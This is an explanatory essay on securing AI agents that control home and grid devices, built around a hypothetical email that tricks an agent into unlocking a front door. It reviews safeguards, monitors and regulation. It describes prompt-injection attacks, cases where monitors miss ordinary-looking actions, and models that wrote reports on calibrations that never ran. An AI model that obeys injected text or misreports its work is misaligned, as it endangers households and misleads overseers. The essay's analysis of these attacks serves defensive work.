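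An updated version of the essay, *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025), puts more weight on integrity, which means that data and computations are correct and complete from the first measurement to the final use. A false reading from a motion sensor is an integrity failure even if no one has stolen any data and every device is working. Schneier expects integrity to be the main security problem of the next decade. He considers it an open question whether people can build a system with integrity out of parts that lack it.

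### An email that unlocks a door

Suppose a family has an AI agent that reads its email and operates the lights, the heating and the front-door lock. While everyone is at work, an email arrives saying that the plumber is outside and the agent should unlock the front door, but nobody has called a plumber. The model treats the email as an instruction and requests the "unlock" tool, much as Gemini did when Nassi and colleagues got it to open windows.

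Schneier (2025) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that nobody can block such attacks as a class with current language models. The safeguards around the model therefore have to work even when a malicious email has changed its behavior.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Does it stop the unlocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials | Whether this agent may operate this device | Yes, if the agent has no permission for the lock |
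| Signed commands | Whether the command is genuine and new | No |
| Signed firmware and attestation | Whether the device runs the expected software | No |
| Fixed limits outside the model | Whether the command breaks a rule | Yes, if a rule covers the case |
| Independent monitor | Whether the command fits the family's request | Probably, if it can hold the command |
| Functions that work offline | Nothing; they keep the lock usable | No, but they can limit how long the door stays open |
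| Revocation | Whether the agent still has permission | Not the first time |

### Credentials limited to named devices

A credential can list what its holder may do and when it expires. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design in which each device comes with a list of its functions, the permission each one requires (such as "door.unlock"), and the range and unit of every number it accepts. A program called the Bridge sits between the AI model and the devices. It gives the agent a signed token with certain permissions and an expiry time, and checks every command against the token and the list. If the token covers only the lights, a request to unlock the door fails, even if an email persuaded the agent to make it.

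This also limits the damage from a stolen login. DJI's servers lacked a check of this kind, so one owner's token worked on about 7,000 vacuums. But if a family wants its agent to let visitors in, the token has to include "door.unlock", and the agent is then permitted to carry out the false plumber's request. An expiry time helps, because a family expecting a real plumber on Tuesday between three and four can grant the permission for that hour only.

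Yang gave five language models hostile prompts about a smart lamp and collected the 675 commands they produced. The Bridge rejected all 138 commands to reboot the lamp, which the models had no permission to issue. Two existing ways of connecting models to devices let all 138 through. The Bridge also rejected 125 (78%) of the 160 commands that came from prompt injection. Most of the 160 commands copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label.

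The 78% partly reflects how well Yang fitted the rules to the test. On an earlier set of commands, the Bridge rejected 30% of the injections. After Yang added limits on the length and form of text, it rejected 50% of the same injections. The result for reboots is more general, because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

The devices in this design don't check tokens themselves. Anyone who can reach the lock without going through the Bridge can therefore ignore the permissions, unless the lock also requires signed commands.

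### Signed commands that cannot be replayed

To sign commands, the Bridge and the lock can share a secret key. For each command, the Bridge calculates a short code, or tag, from the key and the message:

tag = function(key, command, counter, expiry time)

The lock does the same calculation and opens only if the tags match, the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, and the expiry time has not passed. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag, and a recorded command fails because its counter is old. The expiry time blocks a command that an attacker intercepts and delivers hours later, when its counter might still be the highest the lock has seen.

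Signing commands with a separate key for each agent would stop the four kinds of forged command that the message broker accepted in the home system Zhan and colleagues tested. Signing doesn't help if the forger has a key. If the vendor keeps the keys on its servers, the vendor can sign any command, and so can an intruder who takes over those servers.

The lock also accepts the command that the false plumber's email caused, because the command is new and the family's own agent sent it. A signature shows who sent a command but not why. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask, "How do you sign semantics?"

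### Signed firmware and remote attestation

Signed firmware prevents someone without the vendor's key from installing altered software. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what a device is actually running:

1. As the device starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the software changes.
2. The party doing the check sends a random number.
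3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The checking party verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

The random number prevents a device from sending an answer recorded before someone altered the device. Attestation could expose a solar inverter whose altered firmware reports normal readings.

Approved software can still have flaws, and an intruder may exploit one after startup without changing the recorded fingerprints. The vendor usually writes the list of approved software, so a harmful update from the vendor would pass the check. An outsider could catch such an update only by inspecting the source code, building the firmware from it and confirming that the fingerprint matches.

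An AI model's fingerprint could reveal that a service has switched models, but not how the model will respond to an email. In the door example, the lock and the agent are both running the software they should.

### Fixed limits outside the model

Developers often write safety rules into a model's prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends it only for guidance. A fixed limit is ordinary code that sits between the model and the device and rejects any forbidden command, whatever the model has read.

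A rule against unlocking the door while nobody is home would keep out the false plumber, but also a real one. A better rule might allow unlocking only when a family member's own request mentioned the door. *NOMOS* (2026), which studies how to turn written policies into such rules, finds that this kind of restriction interferes little with tasks such as payments and bookings, where users normally name the target. It is far too strict for open-ended messaging, where the agent has to read to find out whom to contact. For most families, unlocking the front door is more like making a payment, so the restriction would suit it.

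#### Tests of whether the code works

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system mainly analyzes data but can also move motors. The researchers ran 50 hostile scenarios on each of four models, using a simulated motor controller. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 runs produced an unsafe command, and nine of these were very large single movements. When code checked commands against limits on position, speed, duration and similar properties, none of the runs did.

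*AEROS* (2026) reports a similar result for robot skills. Its rules blocked every invalid request in 1,800 permission checks, including requests to use a knife, and each check took less than 0.01 milliseconds.

Perfect scores are less impressive for rules written in code than they would be for an AI model, because a movement that a rule forbids can't happen if the programmer coded the rule correctly. The tests confirm that the code is correct, but not that the rules cover every danger.

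#### Tests of whether the rules are good enough

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared weak and strict rules. Their agents did 13 tasks with 12 tools, including one that changed the setting of an industrial actuator, while reading text that contained an attacker's instructions. The researchers counted how many of 33 working attack variants each set of rules would let through. They also ran 156 attacks on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, under each set of rules.

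| Fixed check | Attack variants let through | Successful attacks on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | 86% |
| A list of allowed tools | 27 of 33 | 67% |
| Simple checks on the details of each command | 18 of 33 | 21% |
| Stricter checks on those details | 6 of 33 | 22% |
| Permissions for the current task only, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 of 33 | 8% |

The simple and stricter checks did about equally well on the real model because its commands did not include the disguises that the stricter checks catch and a determined attacker would try, such as a web address that only looks like an approved one.

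All of the remaining 8% came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a pressure report and the attacker made it write a false one. With 12 attacks per task, 8% means that the attack worked every time. The command was allowed, so a stricter check on commands would not have caught it. If another controller used the report to decide whether to open a valve, the false report would have a physical effect.

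An AI detector did better than the strictest fixed check on this model. Combined with labels on outside text, it stopped all 156 attacks. With a smaller model, 10% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 37% of its ordinary tasks, down from 50% without a defense. Aljumaily and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, so they didn't test an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until the detector misses it. Both models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

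Larger models need outside limits too. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), 42% of injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 without a policy. This was a worst-case test, in which the model received the attacker's text as its task. ElMallah and colleagues cite RoboGuard, a system that cut unsafe robot plans from 92% to below 2.5%. Its safety rules are only partly fixed, because a language model first adapts the general rules to the robot's surroundings.

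#### Who writes the rules

Few families will write formal rules for a lock. They could describe what they want and let an AI model translate it into rules, but the translation may contain errors. The *NOMOS* study checks AI-written rules for structural defects before using them. Without one of these checks, attacks succeeded in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of cases in three sets of tests.

A correctly written rule may also be wrong for the situation. ElMallah and colleagues describe an earlier system, IoTGuard, with a rule that the water valve must close when a leak sensor is wet. In their own simulated house, closing the valve is sometimes a mistake, because the sensor is wet from a spill or is faulty and reports water that isn't there.

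Whoever can change a device's rules has a good deal of control over the device. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose defenses for a network gateway from a catalog of ten, and a fixed program makes the final choice. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the program never activated conflicting defenses. But this guarantee assumes that nobody tampers with the program or the catalog. A lock maker that can change a lock's limits through a firmware update can also remove them, so the most important limits should be mechanical, such as an inside handle that always opens the door.

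### A monitor that can stop an action

An independent monitor can compare an action with what the user asked for, which helps in situations that no rule anticipated. Given the delays Zhan and colleagues measured, a monitor would have several hundred milliseconds to stop a lock from turning. Holding the command until the monitor approves it would be safer, because the monitor would not have to respond within that time.

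In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) built a monitor like this for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs inside the core of the operating system, where the agent can't change it. The monitor determines from the user's request which files and internet addresses the task needs, and holds any risky operation outside that list until a separate AI model has judged it. If no verdict arrives in time, the monitor blocks the operation but lets the agent continue with the rest of the task.

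| Agent's model | Successful attacks without the monitor | With the monitor | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor worked best when an attack required something unusual, such as sending a password file to an unknown address. It did much worse when the attack used ordinary actions, such as reading a file or opening a web page. No attack shut it down. Resistance also depended heavily on the model. In the table, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted more attacks without the monitor than the other three models did with it.

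A similar monitor for the house would compare the unlocking with the family's last request. If the family had asked only for a summary of its email, the request to unlock would stand out. If the family had told the agent to deal with any visitors, the monitor would have to judge whether the plumber was real, and the email that fooled the agent might also fool the monitor.

Stopping an action when in doubt isn't always safe for physical devices. It makes sense when the action is unlocking a front door, but not when it is closing a water valve during a flood. For each command, designers have to decide whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse, and how long the device can wait. Schneier and Raghavan describe the choice for AI agents as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A visitor can wait five seconds at the door while a second model checks the command, but a car can't wait that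 long to brake.

#### Asking the owner

The monitor could also send the question to a family member's phone. This would probably stop the attack, because someone who knows there is no plumber would refuse. It works less well if the agent asks all day.

In a simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that a rested person catches 90% of harmful requests. If an attacker can try *n* times and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is:

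1 − 0.9ⁿ

That chance rises to 65% after ten requests and 90% after 22. When the simulated attacker fully controlled the model and a person was the only safeguard, a severe action got through every time. Allowing one request per task and automatically refusing the rest reduced this to 17%. When the strictest fixed check screened requests before they reached the person, no severe action got through. These figures depend on assumptions about attention, and nobody measured real people.

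The family also needs to know whether the door is locked now, and that information should come from the lock. Tripathi and colleagues found that advanced models sometimes wrote complete reports on calibrations that had never run. Their software now passes on a result only if a tool actually ran. An agent could likewise report that it had locked a door that was still open.

### Basic functions without a connection

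A lock with a key or a keypad still works when the vendor's servers are down. A thermostat can keep a house above freezing without a connection, and a robotaxi that loses its connection can leave the road before it stops. These fallbacks take away much of the power that a vendor, a hosting company or a government would have by cutting the connection. They also make it easier for a family to unplug an agent they suspect, because they can still get into the house.

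A lock that relocks after 30 seconds on its own timer won't stop the false plumber's command, but it will keep the door from staying open all afternoon, even if the attacker jams the home network after the command arrives.

Offline functions also give attackers an opening. An attacker might cut a lock's connection because the lock follows simpler rules offline, or because it hasn't yet received the owner's cancellation of an old code. An offline lock should therefore accept fewer kinds of command than a connected one, perhaps only the residents' codes.

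### Taking access back

*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) proposes that people keep their personal data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it, so that they can quickly grant or revoke access and see who has used the data. Schneier has a commercial interest in this proposal because he works at Inrupt, which develops technology for such stores. A similar separation would also help with control of devices. If a hub in the house holds the list of agents that may operate the lock, the family can replace its agent without the vendor's help.

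An owner can revoke access by telling the lock to refuse a credential, which works immediately but only if the lock is online. Or the system can issue credentials that expire quickly. If they last an hour, an agent that has lost its permission could still open a disconnected lock for up to an hour. Shortening that to five minutes would mean that a brief outage also shuts out an agent the family still wants.

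Revocation can prevent a second unlocking, but not the first. The family also has to know what to revoke, so the log should record which email led to the command as well as which agent sent it.

The vendor's access is the hardest to revoke, because the connection that lets the vendor command a smart lock also delivers security updates. An owner who cuts that connection may be left with a lock that has known security flaws. One compromise is to let the owner approve each update, though most owners couldn't judge what they were approving.

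### Voting among several controllers

Aircraft designers often use several computers so that one faulty computer can't cause a crash. A house could similarly have several controllers vote on whether to unlock the door. The number of controllers needed depends on how they can fail.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease considered members that can fail in any way, including by telling different members different things. To tolerate *f* faulty members, a group needs at least:

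3f + 1

So four controllers tolerate one faulty controller, and seven tolerate two.

Three controllers are too few to handle a faulty one. Suppose controller A receives the family's instruction and passes it to B and C. B receives "unlock" from A, but C relays A's message as "stay locked". Either A sent two different messages or C relayed its message incorrectly, and B cannot determine which. A fourth controller, D, gives B another report to compare. If only one of the four is faulty, taking the majority of the messages lets the working controllers agree, and they follow A whenever A is working properly.

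The rule applies when controllers have to agree among themselves using unsigned messages. If they sign their messages, C can't misreport what A said, and a smaller group is enough. If the lock works properly and counts one vote directly from each controller, three controllers are enough to tolerate a faulty one, because the other two outvote it.

All of this assumes that the number of faulty members stays within the limit. For example, suppose each of four controllers has a 5% chance of making the wrong decision about an email, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong, which is more than the group can tolerate, is:

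1 − 0.95⁴ − (4 × 0.05 × 0.95³) ≈ 1.4%

If all four run the same model and read the same email, one flaw can make them all wrong at once. The chance of failure is then 5%, the same as for a single controller, even though the family has paid for three more computers. Using models from different companies would help less than the calculation for independent controllers suggests, because leading models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

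In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw AI controllers fail together in a small test. They filmed 17 scenes in a home, three of which required a device to act. One scene showed a real fall, and another showed a yoga pose that looked like one. All nine arrangements of AI models missed the real fall. A system that took three votes from one model completed none of the three required actions. Three agents with different roles all voted to do nothing in every scene. A system that compared the decisions of two different models completed one of the three actions, but did not raise the alarm for the fall.

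Traditional detectors caught the fall, but they also triggered in the other 16 scenes, and the researchers worked out these responses from the detectors' rules instead of running them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how good such detectors are. It is better evidence that a vote adds little when the voters share a weakness, although newer models might not have this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of evidence, such as a motion sensor that detects a possible fall and an AI model that filters out false alarms. A vote on the door could combine an AI model, a fixed rule about the family's own requests, and a check of whether a resident's phone is nearby. An email might fool the model without affecting the phone check.

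### Duties of loyalty, disclosure and outside audit

Suppose the lock maker signs a contract with a delivery company and updates its agent to let that company's couriers into the hall by default. The unlock command has a valid signature, comes from approved software, and is within the agent's permissions, and every controller follows the new policy. The safeguards allow the command because the lock maker wrote the rules they enforce. A limit that the family controls could block it, but the family would first have to know about the contract.

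Better engineering doesn't solve this problem, because the system is working as its maker intended. In his 2023 essay, Schneier proposes that those who handle people's data should have a duty like that of doctors, lawyers and accountants, who get unusual access to their clients' affairs and in return must act in their clients' best interests. Applied to a lock maker, such a duty would forbid it from using its control of the door to benefit itself at the family's expense. Schneier also argues that regulation should apply to the people and companies behind an AI, since the AI itself is not a person.

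A duty of loyalty is harder to define for devices than for a lawyer with one client. A landlord may own the lock on a tenant's home, and one partner may want to lock the other out. The owner of an electric car wants a full battery by five in the morning, while the grid operator wants to keep a million cars from charging at once. The duty would have to specify whose interests come first and when an emergency overrides them.

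Schneier also calls for laws that require companies to disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. Owners of connected devices would need more specific disclosures about who can send commands, who pays the vendor to influence the agent's choices, and what each update changes. Disclosure helps most when people can choose another product. A tenant whose landlord installed the lock may learn about the courier contract but be unable to do anything about it.

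Some disloyalty would be invisible to any one customer. If a vendor delayed each car's charging by 20 minutes to profit from electricity trading, a household would notice little. An outside auditor who compared the charging times of 200,000 cars with electricity prices could find the pattern. The auditor would need command logs that the vendor can't alter, and enough access to check that the devices' firmware matches its source code. Inspecting the AI model would be less reliable, since even the best method in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues often failed to find a hidden behavior.

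Both versions of *AI and Trust* also recommend public AI models, which universities, nonprofits or governments would build and anyone could use. These would give people an alternative to a company's AI that secretly serves the company. But a government that ran the model behind a country's locks and chargers would gain some of the control that the companies lost, so outside auditors would need the same access to its system as to a company's.

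## Laws and policies on who may hold control

Lawmakers have so far done more about where connected devices come from than about whose interests they serve. Most rules that affect control of devices concern a product's security, its maker's nationality or the company that operates it. Few would help a family if the company that made their lock signed a deal with a courier that went against the family's interests.

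### Security requirements for the product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost every product with software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to inverters. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. The other main requirements, such as secure default settings and security updates, apply from December 2027.

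The act sorts products into classes, and makers of products in the default class assess their own products and declare them compliant. DNV criticizes the act for leaving solar devices in this class. Smart locks are in a stricter class, even though a large inverter maker might be able to destabilize a power grid, which a lock maker can't do. The act classifies products by what a single unit does, but the danger from inverters comes from how many of them one company controls.

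The act also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs it to work. But DNV's study for SolarPower Europe found that the act doesn't address the whole chain of companies with remote access. Other EU rules make the operator of a power plant responsible for its suppliers' security. For a rooftop system, the operator is often a homeowner, who can't supervise a supplier such as Huawei.

### Limits on remote access

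Lithuania lets owners keep Chinese equipment but restricts who may control it. Its law covers solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. According to ESMC, the law bars entities from countries that Lithuania considers a threat to its national security, including China, from having access that lets them change a plant's output or turn it on and off. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* gives deadlines of May 2025 for new installations and May 2026 for existing ones. Manufacturers can still provide updates and maintenance through a third party. In LRT (2024), the energy ministry counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the threshold and said owners would not have to scrap anything.

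The law acts directly on control, but the threshold leaves out ordinary homes. If a rooftop system has a capacity of 10 kW, 300,000 of them reach the level that DNV considers dangerous for the European grid:

300,000 × 10 kW = 3 GW

Lithuania is too small for this gap to matter much there, but an EU-wide copy of its law would have the same gap. Firmware updates are another weakness, because a third party that installs the maker's update without inspecting it also installs anything harmful the maker has put in it.

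DNV proposes an EU rule based on the total capacity that one party can control, so small systems would count toward the total. Companies outside the EU could not control more than a critical amount of capacity, whether by direct command or through firmware, unless they were based in a jurisdiction with strong enforcement. DNV's list of such jurisdictions includes the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. India has a narrower rule. In *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that inverters in India's rooftop support scheme may send data only to servers in India.

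### Restrictions on the supplier

#### The EU's funding rule

In April 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance that denies EU funds to energy projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. According to a spokesperson in pv Europe's *EU funding closed to Chinese inverters, official word pending*, a supplier is high-risk if its owners are registered in a country that the EU has publicly linked to malicious behavior in cyberspace. These countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major supplier of inverters.

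The guidance applies based on who owns the manufacturer rather than how the device is designed. ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* reports that the guidance also covers battery converters and inverters that Chinese-owned companies make in Europe.

Advanced projects could get an exemption if their funders notified the Commission by May 1 and the projects were ready for approval by November 1. The Commission refused to delay the November deadline, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026), and that deadline has now passed. Projects with no connection to the EU grid have until April 15, 2027.

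The EU restriction applies to projects that use EU money, so anyone who uses only private money can still buy inverters from Huawei. The law firm CMS explains in *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* that owners of projects already financed don't automatically have to replace their inverters, although refinancing with EU money may bring them under the rule. SolarPower Europe's *Statement* (2026) complained that in July the industry was still waiting for the rule's reasons and scope in writing.

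#### The proposed Cybersecurity Act

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/05/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that a revised Cybersecurity Act would allow a ban on high-risk inverters in the EU market. The revision, which the Commission proposed in January, would let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and exclude suppliers with ties to them from critical infrastructure. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the Commission or any three member states could request a risk assessment, and mobile networks would have up to 36 months to remove a listed supplier's parts from key equipment. PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* adds that the EU could order the removal of products already in use.

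EU governments have reportedly abandoned the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. They would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). Groothuis, who had warned that Chinese vendors could shut down Europe's grid, criticized the decision. The revision was still a proposal in early December 2026.

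#### US rules on inverters, robots and cars

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes communications equipment, added inverters and mobile robots made in any foreign country to a list of products that can't receive new authorizations. The law firm Pillsbury describes this as a shift from restricting named companies to excluding whole categories of products. Models that were already authorized can stay on the market, and a waiver allows them to receive protective updates until January 1, 2029.

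In August, the FCC narrowed the inverter rule to devices that can work with the public grid and be connected to a network. The law firm Steptoe explains that an inverter counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and more than 65% of its component costs are domestic, or 75% from 2029. An inverter also counts if it qualifies for a US manufacturing tax credit. Foreign makers can apply for an exemption, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that they need a detailed plan to move production to the United States. Moving production doesn't change who can send firmware updates.

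The robot rule covers machines that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds, and have sensors, a network connection and software for navigation or remote control. A new foreign-made robot vacuum seems to qualify, because the weight includes its docking station. Vehicles are exempt, but the Commerce Department has a separate rule for them. As issued in January 2025, it bars passenger cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Restrictions on communication hardware start with model year 2030. The rule addresses foreign control of a fleet, but not a failure like Waymo's in San Francisco.

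#### China's replies

China's commerce ministry said the EU had labeled China high-risk "without any factual evidence" and urged it to lift the funding ban. At the World Trade Organization in June, China asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the Cybersecurity Act's provisions on risky countries and suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). A Chinese trade body said the proposal would exclude high-risk suppliers from 18 critical sectors and go further than security requires.

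Sungrow said it strictly complies with EU rules, and Huawei did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to Abnett, Twidale and Chestney in *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*.

The ministry has a point, since nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese maker misused its access to European inverters. But the Commission's case is mainly about what the makers could do, and DNV's account of their remote access supports that case. The Commission could answer the complaint better if it published its risk assessments.

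#### What the funding rule costs

Estimates of how much solar power the EU rule affects vary widely. The table also draws on S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) and a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in TaiyangNews' *Wood Mackenzie*.

| Source | Solar capacity or projects affected | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abnett and colleagues | At least 14 GW a year, over 20% of new capacity | Inverters 20–40% dearer; about 2% on the whole system |
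| S&P Global | About 20% of projects, mostly large ones | Inverters perhaps 10–20% dearer |
| TaiyangNews | More than 28 GW in total from 2026 to 2030 | Not given |
| IEA | Not given | Just under 2% on large projects; 3–4% or about 20% on small ones, depending on the inverter |

At 14 GW a year, the total over five years would be 70 GW, or 2.5 times Wood Mackenzie's figure. Neither number is a forecast of lost capacity, because most developers can switch suppliers.

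A 10 kW rooftop solar system typically costs about €8,900, according to the IEA. Choosing a supplier outside the high-risk countries would add roughly €270 to €360 for an ordinary inverter, or about €1,800 for a hybrid inverter, which also manages a battery. A household pays this extra cost only if it needs EU money or wants to avoid a Chinese supplier.

Factory capacity is probably not the main bottleneck, since Europe can make about 95 GW of inverters a year and needs about 90 GW, although it doesn't always make the models people want. Switching may be harder in countries where Chinese companies provide most of the local service. Jan Krčmář of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, expects installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. A 2% rise in cost couldn't plausibly cause that drop alone, so his forecast depends on long delays or a shortage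 of service.

### Permits for the operator

After Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan, China suspended new autonomous-driving permits nationwide. Gioino reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension seems to have ended, since San Vicente later reported that China was allowing robotaxis again, although Apollo Go had not resumed commercial service in Wuhan by November.

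Halting permits limits how many cars the next failure can affect, but doesn't repair the ones already on the road. The halt also punished companies whose cars had not failed. Regulators may have had reason to suspect a problem common to the industry, but they never published the cause of the Wuhan failure, so outsiders can't judge whether that suspicion was justified.

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles, and a House bill to create one was still a draft. States can act against an operator, as California did in November when it ordered Waymo off freeways.

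### Audits of the AI vendor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

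None of these deadlines specifically concerns AI that controls devices. An auditor might examine how Google tests a new version of Gemini before it starts interpreting commands in people's homes, but whether auditors have to do this depends on standards that don't exist yet. The six companies don't include Amazon, which runs Alexa+, or any charging company that builds its agent on one of their models, even though the charging company decides which chargers the agent can reach.

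### Schneier's proposals from 2017

In *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, Schneier argued that the market would not secure connected devices because the people who buy and sell them aren't harmed when the devices are used to attack others. Several of his proposed remedies have since become law in some form, mostly in the EU.

| Proposal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One agency for connected systems | Not adopted in the United States, where responsibility is still divided by product |
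| Required testing, updates and secure defaults | Adopted in the EU through the Cyber Resilience Act, with full application in December 2027 |
| Liability for makers | Partly adopted in the EU, where a revised directive treats software as a product; member states have until December 9, 2026 to apply it |
| Interoperability and a right to take data elsewhere | Partly adopted; the EU's Data Act gives users rights to their devices' data, but no general right to run a device with another company's software |
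| Basic functions without a connection | Partly adopted; the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect essential functions, but not explicitly to make them work without the vendor's cloud |
| Connecting less | Hardly adopted; Lithuania cuts off some makers, and the US rule exempts inverters that can't be connected |

Schneier argues for one agency because a phone app can handle health data, control a home's energy use and communicate with a car, which brings it under at least four US agencies. Each has its own rules and limited expertise in software. Trains, cars, aircraft, radio and nuclear power all led to new agencies for similar reasons. Schneier concedes that industry might capture such an agency and that a national body would struggle with an international problem.

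The Cyber Resilience Act somewhat weakens the case for a central agency, because it sets common requirements for many kinds of products without relying on one agency to enforce them. Sector regulators also know things that a central agency would have to learn, such as when a stopped car is more dangerous than a moving one. The stronger reason for a central agency is that somebody has to add up the risk when one company controls devices in several sectors. The agency could collect the information and leave most of the rules to others.

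Two of the proposals are in tension. Interoperability makes it easier to leave a vendor, but Schneier also recommends building some systems that can't work together, so that a fault in one doesn't spread. A charger could satisfy both aims if its owner could choose any company's controller but connect only one at a time.

Schneier also predicted that a fatal disaster would push governments into hasty regulation, but fear of China led them to restrict inverters without one. That fear may explain why the rules concentrate on foreign makers and do less about careless domestic ones.

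### Excluding countries or limiting everyone

Technical limits can't easily stop harmful firmware that a government orders a maker to sign, because the maker holds a genuine key. Excluding the maker prevents this for new devices and is easier to enforce, since an inspector can find out who owns a company more quickly than they can work out what its software will do next year.

Excluding Chinese suppliers does little to stop intruders. In PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026), Ryan Davidson of DNV said the EU rule helps energy sovereignty but "does very little to address the cybersecurity of the infrastructure". He said Chinese makers would still have enough installed capacity to cause disruption, and European makers' products would still lack some necessary protections. The law firm CMS similarly found that the proposed Cybersecurity Act gave too little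 weight to technical criteria.

Exclusion could also concentrate control in fewer companies. The 13 makers in DNV's data shipped 324 GW of inverters to Europe, and the six outside China shipped 99 GW of that. The earlier formula for the effective number of suppliers gives:

all 13 makers: 324² / 18,686 ≈ 5.6

the six others: 99² / 2,059 ≈ 4.8

The drop is small because Huawei already dominates the market. The six would become much larger, though. If they had supplied all 324 GW in their present proportions, Germany's SMA would have shipped:

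324 × (30 / 99) ≈ 98 GW

That is close to Huawei's 114 GW. The smallest of the six would have shipped about 26 GW, and a break-in at any of them could endanger the grid. New suppliers would reduce these figures. Cormac Gilligan of S&P Global sees another 100 GW of potential yearly supply from places such as the United States, the Middle East and India.

Governments could sensibly start with technical limits on every maker, including a cap on how much capacity one party can command. Lithuania's approach could then reduce foreign control of existing devices without replacing them. Excluding makers would add the most protection where nobody can independently check their firmware, but it would leave in place the more than 200 GW of Chinese-made capacity that Abnett and colleagues report is already on Europe's grid.

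### Control that no rule adds up

Suppose one company's AI controls 2 GW of home batteries, 2 GW of car chargers and 1 GW of heat pumps, which customers buy under 20 different brands. The 5 GW total exceeds DNV's 3 GW threshold, but no single brand comes close to it. None of the rules described here would require anyone to calculate that total. The funding guidance applies to who owns the inverter's maker, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to each product individually.

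The EU's AI Act comes closest to limiting how much equipment one AI model may control, though it sets no such limit. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, it can consider the model's reach, including its number of business users. If the Commission decides that it does, the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But a business that uses the model to draft letters counts the same as one that uses it to run 100,000 chargers.

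A rule on combined reach would have to make device companies report which model they use, which cloud hosts it, and how much power or how many vehicles it can control. They would also have to report any fallback model, since a silent switch could move a fleet from one vendor to another. Regulators would then have to decide what to require of a vendor that passes the threshold. They could make it divide its fleet so that no single command can reach all of it, or have an independent company approve large commands. Either requirement would slow emergency repairs, so the rule would need an exception for urgent updates, which an attacker with the vendor's keys would try to use.
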